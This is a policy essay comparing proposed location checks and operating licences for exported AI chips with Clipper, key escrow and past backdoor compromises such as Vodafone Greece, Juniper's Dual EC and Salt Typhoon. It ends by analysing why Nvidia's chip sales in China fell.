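### Blaze's forged access fields

Matt Blaze was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories when the NSA gave him a sample card with a more advanced version of the chip, meant for email and computer files. The agency let him publish what he found. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that users could keep the strong encryption while preventing the police from decrypting their data.

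The receiving chip did not know the sender's unit key, so it could not tell whether the encrypted session key in the access field was genuine. All it could test was the checksum, which had only 2^16, or 65,536, possible values. A random 128-bit string would therefore pass about once in 65,536 tries, and a user could test strings on their own card before sending one. Each try took Blaze 38 milliseconds:

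average search time = 65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds ≈ 42 minutes

The other party's chip would accept the forged field and decrypt the message as usual. Agents who opened the field would find a random device number and a useless session key. Someone with 60 cards could find a forgery in under 45 seconds on average.

Few people would wait 42 minutes for a phone call to connect, but the delay mattered much less for email and stored files. Denning and Smid pointed out that AT&T's telephone device had no connection for testing forged fields, and said that production cards would pause or lock up after too many bad fields. Blaze had considered this remedy and warned that an attacker could then lock out an honest user by adding noise to incoming data. A 32-bit checksum would have been a better fix, since one card would have needed about five years to forge a field at the same speed. But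 fitting it in meant taking bits from the rest of the field or redesigning much of the system.

The flaw defeated only the government's access and did not let anyone listen to a Clipper user. Blaze noted that removing the access field made users safer in one sense. Two people who both wanted to evade the police could use simpler tricks to avoid sending the field at all. Denning and Smid were less worried about such people because they could choose a different encryption product anyway. They were right, but they were conceding a larger objection that NIST had already received, that criminals would be unlikely to use Clipper.

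### Customers and opponents

The government planned to create the first demand itself. In February 1993 the FBI's director, Sessions (1993), sent the National Security Council a briefing that proposed buying 9,000 of AT&T's devices for about $9 million, probably with money from forfeited assets. In its public announcement, the White House promised to buy "several thousand". Blaze later wrote, in a note to a photograph, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, that the government was the only major customer and that most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years. No company other than AT&T brought a full Clipper product to market.

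NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Divided among 9,000 phones, the running cost would have been nearly $1,800 per phone each year, more than the price of the phone itself. Clipper needed far more users than the government could supply.

Nearly all of the 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals who sent comments to NIST opposed the standard. The Electronic Frontier Foundation collected and forwarded 225 of the 298 comments, so the total mostly reflects a well-organised campaign. The industry figures are more informative. Fifteen of the 22 organisations objected to the secret cipher, and 19 were concerned that the government had not announced the details of the escrow system.

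The opposition also reached Congress. In May 1994, Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography who worked for Sun Microsystems, testified to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of a group of more than 50 computer, communications and public-interest organisations (Diffie, 1994, *Key Escrow*). Walker (1994), who belonged to a NIST group looking for alternatives to Clipper, criticised both the programme and the strict export controls on encryption.

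The public seemed to agree with the critics. In a poll of 1,000 Americans for Time and CNN, two-thirds said that protecting the privacy of phone calls mattered more than preserving police wiretaps. After pollsters described Clipper to them, 80% opposed it. Huffman (2008), in *Quote of the day*, reproduces these results from Time's March 1994 article *Who Should Keep the Keys?* The 80% figure depends on how the pollsters described the chip, but the answers to the general question also favored privacy.

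Critics particularly worried that Clipper would put off foreign buyers. At the May hearing, Leahy (1994), a Democratic senator, questioned whether American companies could find "any foreign buyers" for encryption whose keys the US government held. Eight industry organisations had told NIST that the standard would make American companies less competitive abroad. These predictions came from Americans, including companies that stood to lose sales, and Clipper sold too poorly in the US to test them. They were still reasonable, because the rules for releasing keys covered intelligence wiretaps as well as criminal investigations, and a foreign company had little say over either.

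The programme was less voluntary than its description suggested. In 1993 the White House would not rule out legal limits on other encryption, and 200 of the individuals who wrote to NIST wanted a guarantee that Clipper was not a first step towards a ban. By February 1994 the administration had promised not to propose such limits, but it kept export controls that treated encryption as a weapon. Companies could not expect a licence to export strong encryption without escrow, and Blaze recalls that this discouraged them from putting strong encryption in their products at all.

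### Why Clipper failed

Blaze's discovery probably didn't cause Clipper's failure. Most of the industry bodies that commented had rejected the chip in 1993, months before the New York Times put his finding on its front page. Blaze thinks that his paper may have hastened Clipper's end but that key escrow would have failed even with a sound checksum.

He gives more weight to cost. By the 1990s, software could encrypt data for almost nothing, while Clipper required a special chip. AT&T's sales offer some support for this view. The company also made versions of its device without Clipper, yet the government remained the line's only major customer, which suggests that few private buyers wanted a $1,000 telephone encryption device, with or without the chip. The comparison is imperfect because one of those versions had a very weak cipher, and AT&T recalled the original DES version soon after the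 government announced Clipper.

Cheaper alternatives were probably the main reason Clipper did not sell. But companies also resisted escrow in software, where adding encryption cost little, and distrust explains that resistance better than price does. Distrust therefore probably did more than price to stop the schemes that followed Clipper.

### Key recovery and the two expert reports

Later key escrow schemes replaced the chip with software and often let private companies hold the keys. Officials began to call the idea "key recovery". At the end of 1996, the US government began letting companies export DES-strength products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. The British government promoted its own escrow protocol and hoped that software companies would build it into their products.

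The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) treats escrow as a broad concept that can be implemented in many ways. In a statement that Gillogly (1996) posted to a mailing list, the council's committee advised the government not to promote escrow aggressively. The committee called it "relatively untried" and noted that the liability of companies holding the keys was unsettled. It suggested that the government gain experience by using escrow itself, and said businesses should adopt it only if they needed it.

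In 1997, 11 cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, Diffie and Bruce Schneier, published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. Governments wanted fast, round-the-clock access to almost all encrypted data without the user's knowledge. The group assessed these requirements rather than a particular design. They argued that any system that met them would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than one without such access. Stores of keys would attract thieves and tempt insiders, and a system serving thousands of police agencies in many countries would be too complex to secure with confidence.

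The 1997 group also explained why the market would not provide what the police wanted. A company may need a spare key to its stored files in case an employee leaves or forgets a password. It has almost no use for a spare key to a phone call that has ended, because the people on the call can talk again.

By the end of the decade the government had given up and relaxed its export rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) judged that the new policy seemed to satisfy industry, although privacy groups still worried about surveillance. Wiretaps kept working for some time. Blaze reports that investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 cases in 2010 and still got the evidence in all six.

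The dispute returned after Apple and Google announced in 2014 that they would encrypt phones by default. The FBI's director and the British prime minister called for ways to read encrypted data. In July 2015 most of the 1997 authors and several new ones responded with *Keys Under Doormats*. *Keys Under Doormats* argued that such access would do more damage than in the 1990s because people depended on the internet for much more, and that it would conflict with forward secrecy, the practice of discarding keys after use so that a stolen key cannot decrypt earlier messages. The paper also raised a problem that applies directly to AI chips. If one government can require access to a product sold worldwide, others can demand the same, and the maker has to decide which to obey.

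Neither report contains an experiment, and some of the authors had opposed Clipper from the start, so the reports are only as strong as their reasoning. Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, gave one of the better replies in 2018. He argued that phone makers already protect the keys they use to sign updates and could protect access keys in the same way. Critics answered that makers rarely use their signing keys, whereas police requests would require using an access key every day, creating more chances for a mistake or theft. Operating licences for AI chips would have the same problem, because an issuer would have to sign renewals every day.

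### How well Nvidia's comparison holds

Nvidia's objection to central weaknesses is sound. The FBI acknowledged the problem before the public had heard of Clipper, when the Sessions briefing warned that "compromise of the list could allow unauthorized access". An AI chip control that relied on one signing key would have the same weakness. Nvidia is also right that government access reduced confidence in the product, as the comments and the poll show.

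Nvidia is less accurate about the technical flaw when it says researchers found problems that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. A user could alter software to forge access fields, but the victim was the government. The closest equivalent for an AI chip would be a smuggler who forged a location reply or an operating licence. That would be a good reason to doubt that a control would catch smugglers, but it would not show that the control endangered honest owners.

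Nvidia's criticism of secret backdoors doesn't quite fit Clipper, because the government announced the access feature and kept the cipher, Skipjack, secret. Nvidia's firmware is also closed, but the government at least let outside experts examine Skipjack, and they reported no significant risk of a hidden way in. The NSA published the cipher in 1998.

The table compares Clipper with the two main kinds of control proposed for AI chips.

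| | Clipper | Timed location check | Expiring operating licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the issuing state could do | Listen to calls | Learn roughly where a chip is | Stop a chip by refusing renewal |
| What a thief could do with the central keys | Listen to calls | Pass off a fake chip as genuine | Issue licences for smuggled chips |
| What would happen if the issuer lost the keys | Police could not listen, but phones would work | Checks might fail, but chips would run | Chips would stop as their licences ran out |

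A timed location check is much milder than Clipper because it decrypts nothing. An off switch could be worse for the owner because it threatens use of the chip rather than the secrecy of messages. Clipper posed a small threat of this kind, since its chips would not decrypt without a valid access field, but nobody could use that rule to switch off phones at a chosen moment.

NIST estimated that Clipper would withstand attack by a specialised laboratory with $1 million to $4 million for one to four years. The higher sum would buy about 130 H100 GPUs at roughly $30,000 each, so a large smuggling operation might be able to afford a similar attack. It would gain less if every GPU had its own key, because the key from one GPU would help to disguise only that GPU, whereas opening one Clipper chip would have exposed the cipher and the family key that all the others used. A modern chip might be much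 harder or easier to open than Clipper, so these sums are only a rough guide.

Clipper's commercial failure is a poor guide to how a compulsory control would fare. People who distrusted Clipper could encrypt their data with cheap software instead, but software cannot replace the GPUs in a data centre.

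## Mandated controls as a target for criminals and foreign states

So few people used the Clipper chip that its stored keys were hardly worth stealing. A control that the US government required in every exported AI chip would be a much more valuable target, because whoever took it over could use it against every owner of those chips at once.

### How an outsider inherits a control

A chip accepts any order with a valid signature, so anyone who can produce such an order has the same control over the chip as the issuer. An intruder might steal the signing key, break into the server that signs orders, log in as an employee who approves requests, or change the software before the maker signs it.

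| What an intruder takes over | In a location service | In an operating-licence system |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Could certify that a smuggled chip is in an allowed country | Could license smuggled chips |
| Servers | Could read customers' records or falsify results | Could stop all renewals |
| Staff account | Could look up chosen customers | Could refuse renewals to chosen customers |
| Source code | Could make the software collect more data | Could change when chips stop |

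A stolen licence key would keep chips running, so it would be more useful to a smuggler than to a saboteur. A ransomware gang that knew nothing about chips could stop them without the key by disabling the issuer's servers until the licences and any grace period ran out. If chips were instead designed to stop on a shutdown command, disabling the servers would not stop them, but a thief with the key could stop every chip that the command reached.

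If a licence key were stolen, the issuer would also have to get a new public key into every chip to make the stolen key useless. Until all the owners had installed the update, the issuer could either let chips keep accepting the old key, including on the thief's licences, or stop the chips of honest owners who had not yet updated. In Petrie's embedded security blocks, the public key could not be replaced at all, because it is part of the wiring.

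### The wiretaps at Vodafone Greece

From August 2004 to March 2005, someone tapped the mobile phones of about 100 people in Greece. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, peace activists, and an employee of the US embassy. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the events in *The Athens Affair*, largely from testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee.

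The intruders used a wiretap function built into Vodafone's telephone exchanges. Ericsson, the Swedish company that made the exchanges, had written it so that police with a court warrant could tap calls. It copies a call as the exchange connects it and sends the copy to a police line. Ericsson also sold a separate program in which phone company staff enter each warrant, so that an auditor can compare the warrants with the active taps. Vodafone Greece had not bought that program, but a general software upgrade in early 2003 had installed the wiretap function anyway.

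The intruders installed their software in three exchanges in the days before the Athens Olympics opened on 13 August 2004, and in a fourth that October. The software changed 29 of the roughly 1,760 modules that ran an exchange, started taps directly, and sent the copied calls to a group of 14 mobile phones. It also hid itself from the commands that technicians used to list running programs.

The taps were discovered by accident after about seven months. On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software and unintentionally stopped some text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate what seemed to be an ordinary fault, and on 4 March Ericsson reported that it had found unauthorised software.

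Vodafone's chief executive had the software removed within days. Prevelakis and Spinellis think this warned the intruders and deprived the police of their best chance to locate the 14 phones. But in their timeline, the phones made no calls after 4 March, before the software was removed. That would fit a leak from inside one of the companies, though it could be a coincidence. Vodafone later lost access logs in an upgrade and destroyed the visitor books for one site under its normal retention policy. A Greek regulator fined it €76 million.

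The culprits were still unknown when the article appeared in 2007. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a suspect, a former US embassy official whom press reports linked to the CIA.

The case is the clearest example of an outsider using a lawful control for its original purpose but against the wrong people. It also shows that a customer can receive such a function in an update without ordering it. The existing control made the intruders' job easier, but they still had to write the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of specialised code.

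### Dual EC in Juniper's firewalls

Juniper Networks, an American company, sold firewalls that created encrypted links between offices. The encryption needed random numbers that no outsider could predict. In October 2008 Juniper began producing these numbers with Dual EC, a generator that the NSA had designed and NIST had made a federal standard.

Dual EC relies on two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which multiplying a point by a number is easy and undoing the multiplication is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number s, its state. At each step it computes:

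output = x(s × Q)

next state = x(s × P)

Here x means the first coordinate of the resulting point. Now suppose that someone knows a number d for which P = d × Q. Then:

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

Anyone who knows d can turn an output into the generator's next state and predict every number that follows. As far as is publicly known, nobody else can. Whoever chooses Q can choose it so that they know d.

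Juniper used its own Q and has never explained how it generated the value. The company said in 2013 that a second generator processed Dual EC's output, which would have blocked the prediction. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues examined dozens of versions of the firewall software in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018) and found that the second generator never ran, because two parts of the program shared a counter. The laboratory that certified the product missed this fault. The same 2008 release also lengthened a random value that the firewall sends openly when it sets up a link. An eavesdropper could then see 30 of an output's 32 bytes, leaving 65,536 possibilities for the other two.

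By August or September 2012, intruders had got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q, presumably with one whose d they knew. Juniper unknowingly distributed the altered software in its official releases until it discovered the change in December 2015. By April 2013, a separate change had added a hidden password that gave full control of the firewall. Checkoway and colleagues tested the encryption flaw by putting their own Q into a firewall they had bought, and decrypted its connections.

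Ordinary testing could not have revealed the swap, because numbers made with the intruders' Q look as random as numbers made with Juniper's. It is unknown how many customers' traffic the intruders read. Customers at risk included telecommunications companies and US military agencies, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Star as *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021).

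It is less certain who the original weakness was built for. PCrisk's *New Investigations Shed Light on the Juniper Attacks* summarises a Bloomberg investigation, whose sources said the Pentagon had tied some contracts to Juniper's use of Dual EC. Documents Bloomberg obtained blamed the 2012 change on APT5, a Chinese state-sponsored group. The Defense Department declined to discuss the contracts, and CyberScoop reported years after the breach that the US government had published no assessment of who was responsible. Nobody has shown that the NSA or anyone else knew the secret value d for Juniper's original Q. If Bloomberg's reporting is right, the Pentagon asked for a generator that a foreign state later used against American equipment.

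### Salt Typhoon and the US wiretap systems

A 1994 US law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires phone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024 investigators found that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had gained access to some of the systems used for these wiretaps. In a joint statement that November, the FBI and CISA (2024) said hackers affiliated with China had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that was "subject to U.S. law enforcement requests pursuant to court orders". ASIS, an association of security professionals, likewise lists the systems used for court-ordered surveillance among what the hackers obtained.

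The group breached at least nine major American telecommunications and broadband providers, including Verizon and AT&T, and targeted the phones of politicians including Donald Trump (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). A broader count in *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (SC Media, 2026) puts the number of compromised companies in the hundreds. US investigators began working on the case in late spring or early summer 2024. A 2025 joint advisory from the United States and its allies dated the hackers' wider activity to at least 2021, so parts of the campaign may have gone undetected for about three years. How long the hackers had access to the wiretap systems is not public.

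Salt Typhoon is a somewhat weaker example of a backdoor turned against its owner than critics of government access often suggest. A senior FBI official said the wiretap systems were just one of several targets, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). Phone companies would hold call records even without a wiretap law, and none of these accounts describes the hackers starting new wiretaps, as the intruders in Greece did. But the wiretap systems did give the hackers something extra, since a list of the phones that US courts have allowed the FBI to monitor could tell a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI had discovered.

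A June 2022 report for CISA had warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's phone networks, and the agency withheld it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. It is hard to know whether he is right. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one weakness named in the report for early reconnaissance, but not to get into the networks.

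T-Mobile detected the hackers early and largely escaped. Its cybersecurity chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable to a compromised system. An AI data centre could defend itself in the same way, but if its chips needed licences, the owner would then have to deliver renewals by another route before the existing licences expired.

The authorities that operate a control can be as exposed as the companies that install it. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal activity on the network it uses to manage wiretaps. Officials classed the breach as a "major incident", and the intruders had exploited a commercial internet provider's infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The notice to Congress did not name a culprit. In December, US officials told the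 New York Times that they suspected hackers tied to China of using AI tools to breach several agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). A chip-licensing office is unlikely to protect its systems better than the CIA does.

### What stolen signing keys allowed

In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia and leaked part of it, including two of the company's code-signing certificates and their secret keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some old driver signatures for compatibility, and within days criminals were signing malicious programs as Nvidia. The theft did not let them write firmware that Nvidia's GPUs would accept, because the GPUs check a different key. No public evidence suggests that Lapsus$ obtained that key.

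Lapsus$ also demanded that Nvidia remove the limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards. Criminals would have a stronger motive to blackmail the company if chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars needed a licence to operate.

A theft from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI in 2023 came closer to the feared case. The security company Binarly found that the leaked files contained keys for signing the firmware of 57 products, and keys for an Intel start-up check on 116. Losing the start-up check keys was worse because MSI could not replace them on computers it had already sold, where the hardware permanently stores the value the keys have to match. A thief could sign altered start-up firmware that those computers would accept, but would still have to get it onto each one.

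In 2023 a Chinese group used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary, whose department runs the export controls on AI chips. The key signed the digital passes that let people into their email accounts. Microsoft's own servers accepted passes the hackers forged with it, so the hackers did not need to break into the victims' computers. They had access for at least six weeks before the State Department noticed. A government review board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how they had obtained the key, which dated from 2016.

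A stolen key is most dangerous when it works on a central service. If it works only on separate devices, the thief also needs a way to reach them. The Juniper intruders reached devices by changing the company's source code, which Juniper then delivered to customers. Even a perfectly guarded signing key does not prevent this kind of attack, because the company signs the altered code.

Attackers may one day be able to forge operating licences without stealing the signing key. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December 2026, US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some encryption systems now in use but do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". If such a discovery ever broke the signatures on operating licences, the issuer would have the same trouble replacing them as after a key theft.

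### Exposed data and stopped chips

A compromised location service would mainly expose data. A foreign state that copied the chip register that the Chip Security Act allows would know where its rivals' computing power is, which could help it choose targets for spying or, in a war, for missiles. The chips would keep running, and their owners might not learn of the theft for years. The owners would also struggle to undo the damage, because data centres are hard to move.

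Owners would notice a hijacked off switch within minutes, and they could recover once the issuer had restored the licences. The harm would come from the number of chips that stopped together. Take one million chips that stand idle for 72 hours, and suppose that an hour of computing on each is worth $2:

loss = 1,000,000 × 72 × $2 = $144 million

If such an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the average loss is:

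average yearly loss = 0.01 × $144 million = $1.44 million

The average loss would be $1.44 per chip per year, which is trivial for a GPU worth about $30,000. But the loss would be zero in 99 years out of 100 and $144 million over three days in the remaining year. The chance of at least one such loss in a decade is about 10%.

The average loss is also $1.44 million a year for a group of 100 separate data centres with 10,000 chips each, if every site has an independent 1% yearly chance of a three-day failure. But in most years at most one site fails, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million. A site that fails can also rent computing power from the others, which is impossible when a shared off switch stops all the chips.

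The price of $2 an hour is only a rough guide to the harm. A company training a model could usually resume from its last saved copy, so it would lose time but little work. A hospital or bank that relied on the chips for a live service could lose far more than the cost of renting them. The 1% is an assumption, because nobody has operated such a system, so there is no record for estimating its failure rate.

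The design could also greatly reduce the loss. If chips had 30-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, a three-day failure of the issuer would cost about 5% as much, or $7.2 million, and a week's grace period would prevent that loss too. The loss would reach the full $144 million only if every chip stopped at the start, as might happen with a hijacked shutdown command or an altered update.

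### How much risk a control would add

Supporters of chip controls can reply that GPU owners already live with this danger, because a thief who obtained Nvidia's firmware key could sign code that slowed or disabled their GPUs. A comparison should therefore count only the risk that a new control adds. This reply defeats the simplest argument against controls, that any central key is unacceptable, because that argument would also rule out buying a modern GPU.

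The strength of the reply depends mainly on what a thief would need besides the key. Today, altered firmware does nothing until the owner installs it. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals Nvidia's key or slips bad code past its engineers, and then a 5% chance that the result reaches a million chips before anyone notices. The combined chance is 0.05%, and the expected loss from a three-day stoppage is $72,000 a year. A licensing service with its own 1% annual chance of stopping all the chips for three days would add an expected loss of $1.44 million a year, or 20 times as much.

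If most owners installed updates automatically, the 5% might be 80%. The existing risk would then average $1.15 million, and the licensing service would only a little more than double it. These figures are invented and probably understate the existing risk, since malicious firmware might damage chips permanently. But they help explain why two reasonable people could disagree about the reply if one had in mind a cloud company that updates weekly and the other an isolated laboratory.

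The reply works best for a simple timed location check. The check can't stop the chip, whatever the result, and it adds risk only through the landmark servers, the opening in the firewall and any records the operator keeps. A neocloud that already sends telemetry to Nvidia through Fleet Intelligence would expose little more.

An operating-licence key would be much harder to protect than the firmware key, even if Nvidia itself issued the licences. The licence key would be used daily, like the access keys in Ozzie's proposal, on servers that customers could reach, and more employees would need access to it. Splitting signing power among several parties would make one stolen key less useful, but the chips would still stop working if the parties' shared system failed.

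Juniper's case offers evidence for both sides. The intruders delivered their change through the company's normal releases, which supports the claim that a maker's update system is already dangerous without any government control. But they had to replace only a constant and its matching test value, because Juniper had built the rest of the mechanism four years earlier. Checkoway and colleagues point out that adding such access to a product that lacked the mechanism would generally require "extremely invasive changes" and carry a greater risk of discovery. Similarly, an intruder who wanted to stop GPUs today would have to write the shut-off, hide it from Nvidia's engineers and wait for owners to install it. If every chip already contained a tested shut-off, the intruder would only have to change the conditions that trigger it.

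The reply fails for an owner who keeps a data centre offline and never updates it, because someone who stole Nvidia's firmware key could do nothing to those chips. If the same chips needed a new licence every 30 days, an attack on the licensing office in another country could stop them within a month.

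## How distrust changes what buyers do

Distrust costs a chipmaker money only when buyers change their orders. In China this usually happens in stages. Officials or state media issue a warning, then officials tell companies what not to buy, through a rule or a quiet instruction. The companies look for alternatives and either switch or, if nothing else is good enough, stay with their old supplier. By late 2026 Nvidia had lost most of its share of the Chinese market, partly because of these steps, yet large Chinese companies were still ordering far more of its chips than they could get.

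### China after the summons

The notices discouraging companies from using the H20 went out within two weeks of the July 2025 summons. According to the Financial Times, Chinese officials were partly reacting to a televised remark by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. The newspaper also reported that in September the CAC told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another weakened Nvidia chip made for China. Some of the companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of these chips.

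Under a firmer rule that Reuters reported in November 2025, new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

The effect on H20 sales was drastic. Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, before the US government blocked sales, and about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025, when Washington was allowing them again. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said large orders had not come because of geopolitics and growing competition in China.

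Washington then allowed a much better chip, the H200, and Beijing became the main obstacle to sales. Reuters reported in January 2026 that China had conditionally approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. But according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, Nvidia first shipped H200s under the new US licences in the quarter that ended on 26 July, and they made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue. In July, officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training AI models. The total might be under 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference (running finished models).

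AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that sales rose to $2.4 billion in the following quarter, after which Nvidia stopped the shipments without giving a reason. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $115.8 billion in total revenue Nvidia announced for the quarter. China's share had been 13% in the financial year before the summons, but comparing the two percentages exaggerates the loss because Nvidia's business elsewhere grew several times over. In dollars, Chinese sales fell by a little under half, from an average of about $4.3 billion a quarter that year. The older figure also includes gaming cards and other products.

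Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). This number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because even at $20,000 each the chips would be worth $12 billion, and Nvidia's licensed sales over the two quarters came to less than $3.3 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet counted many of the stored chips as sold, or the sources overstated the number.

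### What replaced Nvidia's chips

Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Alibaba's chip unit had 7% of the market and Cambricon 5%, and nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments. Nvidia's share was about 95% before the US export controls, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in an interview quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

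Huawei's growth could have replaced only about half of Nvidia's lost shipments. Nvidia's 44% fall to 678,000 chips implies a loss of about 530,000 from roughly 1.21 million a year earlier, while Huawei gained at most 270,000. Chips also differ greatly in power, so unit counts are a poor measure of how much computing each company supplied. Li (2026) makes this distinction in the headline *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

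It is also unclear which Nvidia chips make up the 678,000. Licensed H200s can account for only a small part of them. IDC did not list the products or say whether it had counted the B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). US rules bar both chips from China, so if IDC counted them, some of Nvidia's remaining share came from smuggling.

### Security fears or industrial policy

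Four explanations for Nvidia's decline overlap, and each of them would leave somewhat different evidence.

| Explanation | What one would expect | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of kill switches or spying | The strictest limits apply where a shutdown or leak would do most harm, including to chips already running | State-funded sites face the strictest rule, but no known order makes finished data centres remove their chips |
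| Industrial policy | The strictest limits apply where Chinese chips are good enough | Officials preferred Chinese chips for inference and allowed some Nvidia chips for training |
| US restrictions | Sales recover once Washington allows them | H20 sales stayed close to zero, and H200 sales only partly recovered |
| Product quality | Companies choose Chinese chips without being told to | Companies kept trying to buy Nvidia's |

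Quality is the weakest explanation. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). These cards are weaker than the H200 and comply with US export rules.

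Those orders probably overstate real demand. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of them, and buyers who expect to receive a tenth of what they order have reason to order ten times what they need. But even a tenth would be 300,000 cards worth $3.5 billion, ordered by companies that had heard their own government accuse Nvidia of hiding backdoors.

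Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which is why the US government wrote its November 2026 rule on remote access. A company that seriously expected Washington to switch off its chips would be unlikely to run its work on American chips abroad, where it controls neither the building nor the firewall. So the companies seem to think the risk is worth taking. Their government may reasonably disagree, because a shutdown that one company could survive would be much worse if it hit the country's whole AI industry at once.

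The preference for Chinese chips in inference fits two explanations. Chinese chips are more competitive at inference than at training, so a government that wanted to build up Huawei would start there. But a shutdown would do more harm to live services, which depend on inference, than to training, so a planner worried about kill switches might also prefer Chinese chips for inference.

The state-funding rule is more revealing because it banned all foreign chips, not just those with suspected flaws. Officials could instead have allowed Nvidia's chips in isolated data centres or after an examination. The Chinese research firm ICwise wrote in a note that the CAC's inquiry also served to remind companies not to depend on a single chip, according to *Nvidia’s H20 chip faces growing distrust in China amid alleged backdoors* (2025). ICwise later removed the note. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains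 Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes Nvidia's difficulties to US restrictions, Beijing's promotion of Chinese chips and the need for import approvals, without mentioning backdoors.

Industrial policy therefore seems to explain more of the decline since August 2025 than fear of a kill switch, although US restrictions had already created the gap that Chinese chipmakers filled. Beijing's future decisions could test this. If it relaxed its limits whenever Huawei could not make enough chips, that would point to industrial policy. If it relaxed them after Nvidia let Chinese engineers inspect its firmware, or treated offline data centres more leniently than connected ones, security would look more important. A published test of the H20 would be better evidence than any of these decisions.

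### Micron, Intel and Huawei

Micron is the clearest case of a warning that led to lost sales. The CAC never published the flaws it said it had found in the company's memory chips. It had opened its review on the day Japan announced limits on chipmaking equipment exports, and many observers saw the review as retaliation for American and allied export controls.

In May 2023 the CAC barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's chips. A month later Micron said that about half of its sales to customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong, or a low-double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue, were at risk. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered from the ban. Micron planned to keep selling to Chinese car and phone makers, which the ban did not cover.

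Customers could leave Micron fairly easily because the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make similar memory chips. Replacing Nvidia is much harder because companies also have to adapt software written for its GPUs. That may be why the CAC has never formally banned Nvidia's products, as it did Micron's, and has instead relied on informal instructions and import approvals that it can change quickly.

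A Chinese industry group's warning about Intel, which was not backed by any rule, had little visible effect on the company. In October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China called for a security review of Intel's products, complaining of frequent flaws and unreliable processors and describing a management system built into the chips as a backdoor. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, did not announce a review in the months that followed. China provided 29% of Intel's revenue in 2024, up from 27% in 2023, though most of the 2024 sales came before the accusation. Government guidelines from December 2023 probably mattered more, because they steered official buyers towards a list of approved processors that were all Chinese.

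Western governments have treated Huawei's network equipment similarly. In July 2020 the British government told phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It expected this to cost up to £2 billion and delay the country's 5G networks by two to three years. The companies could buy from Ericsson and Nokia instead, but the long deadline shows that replacing distrusted equipment can take years once it is installed.

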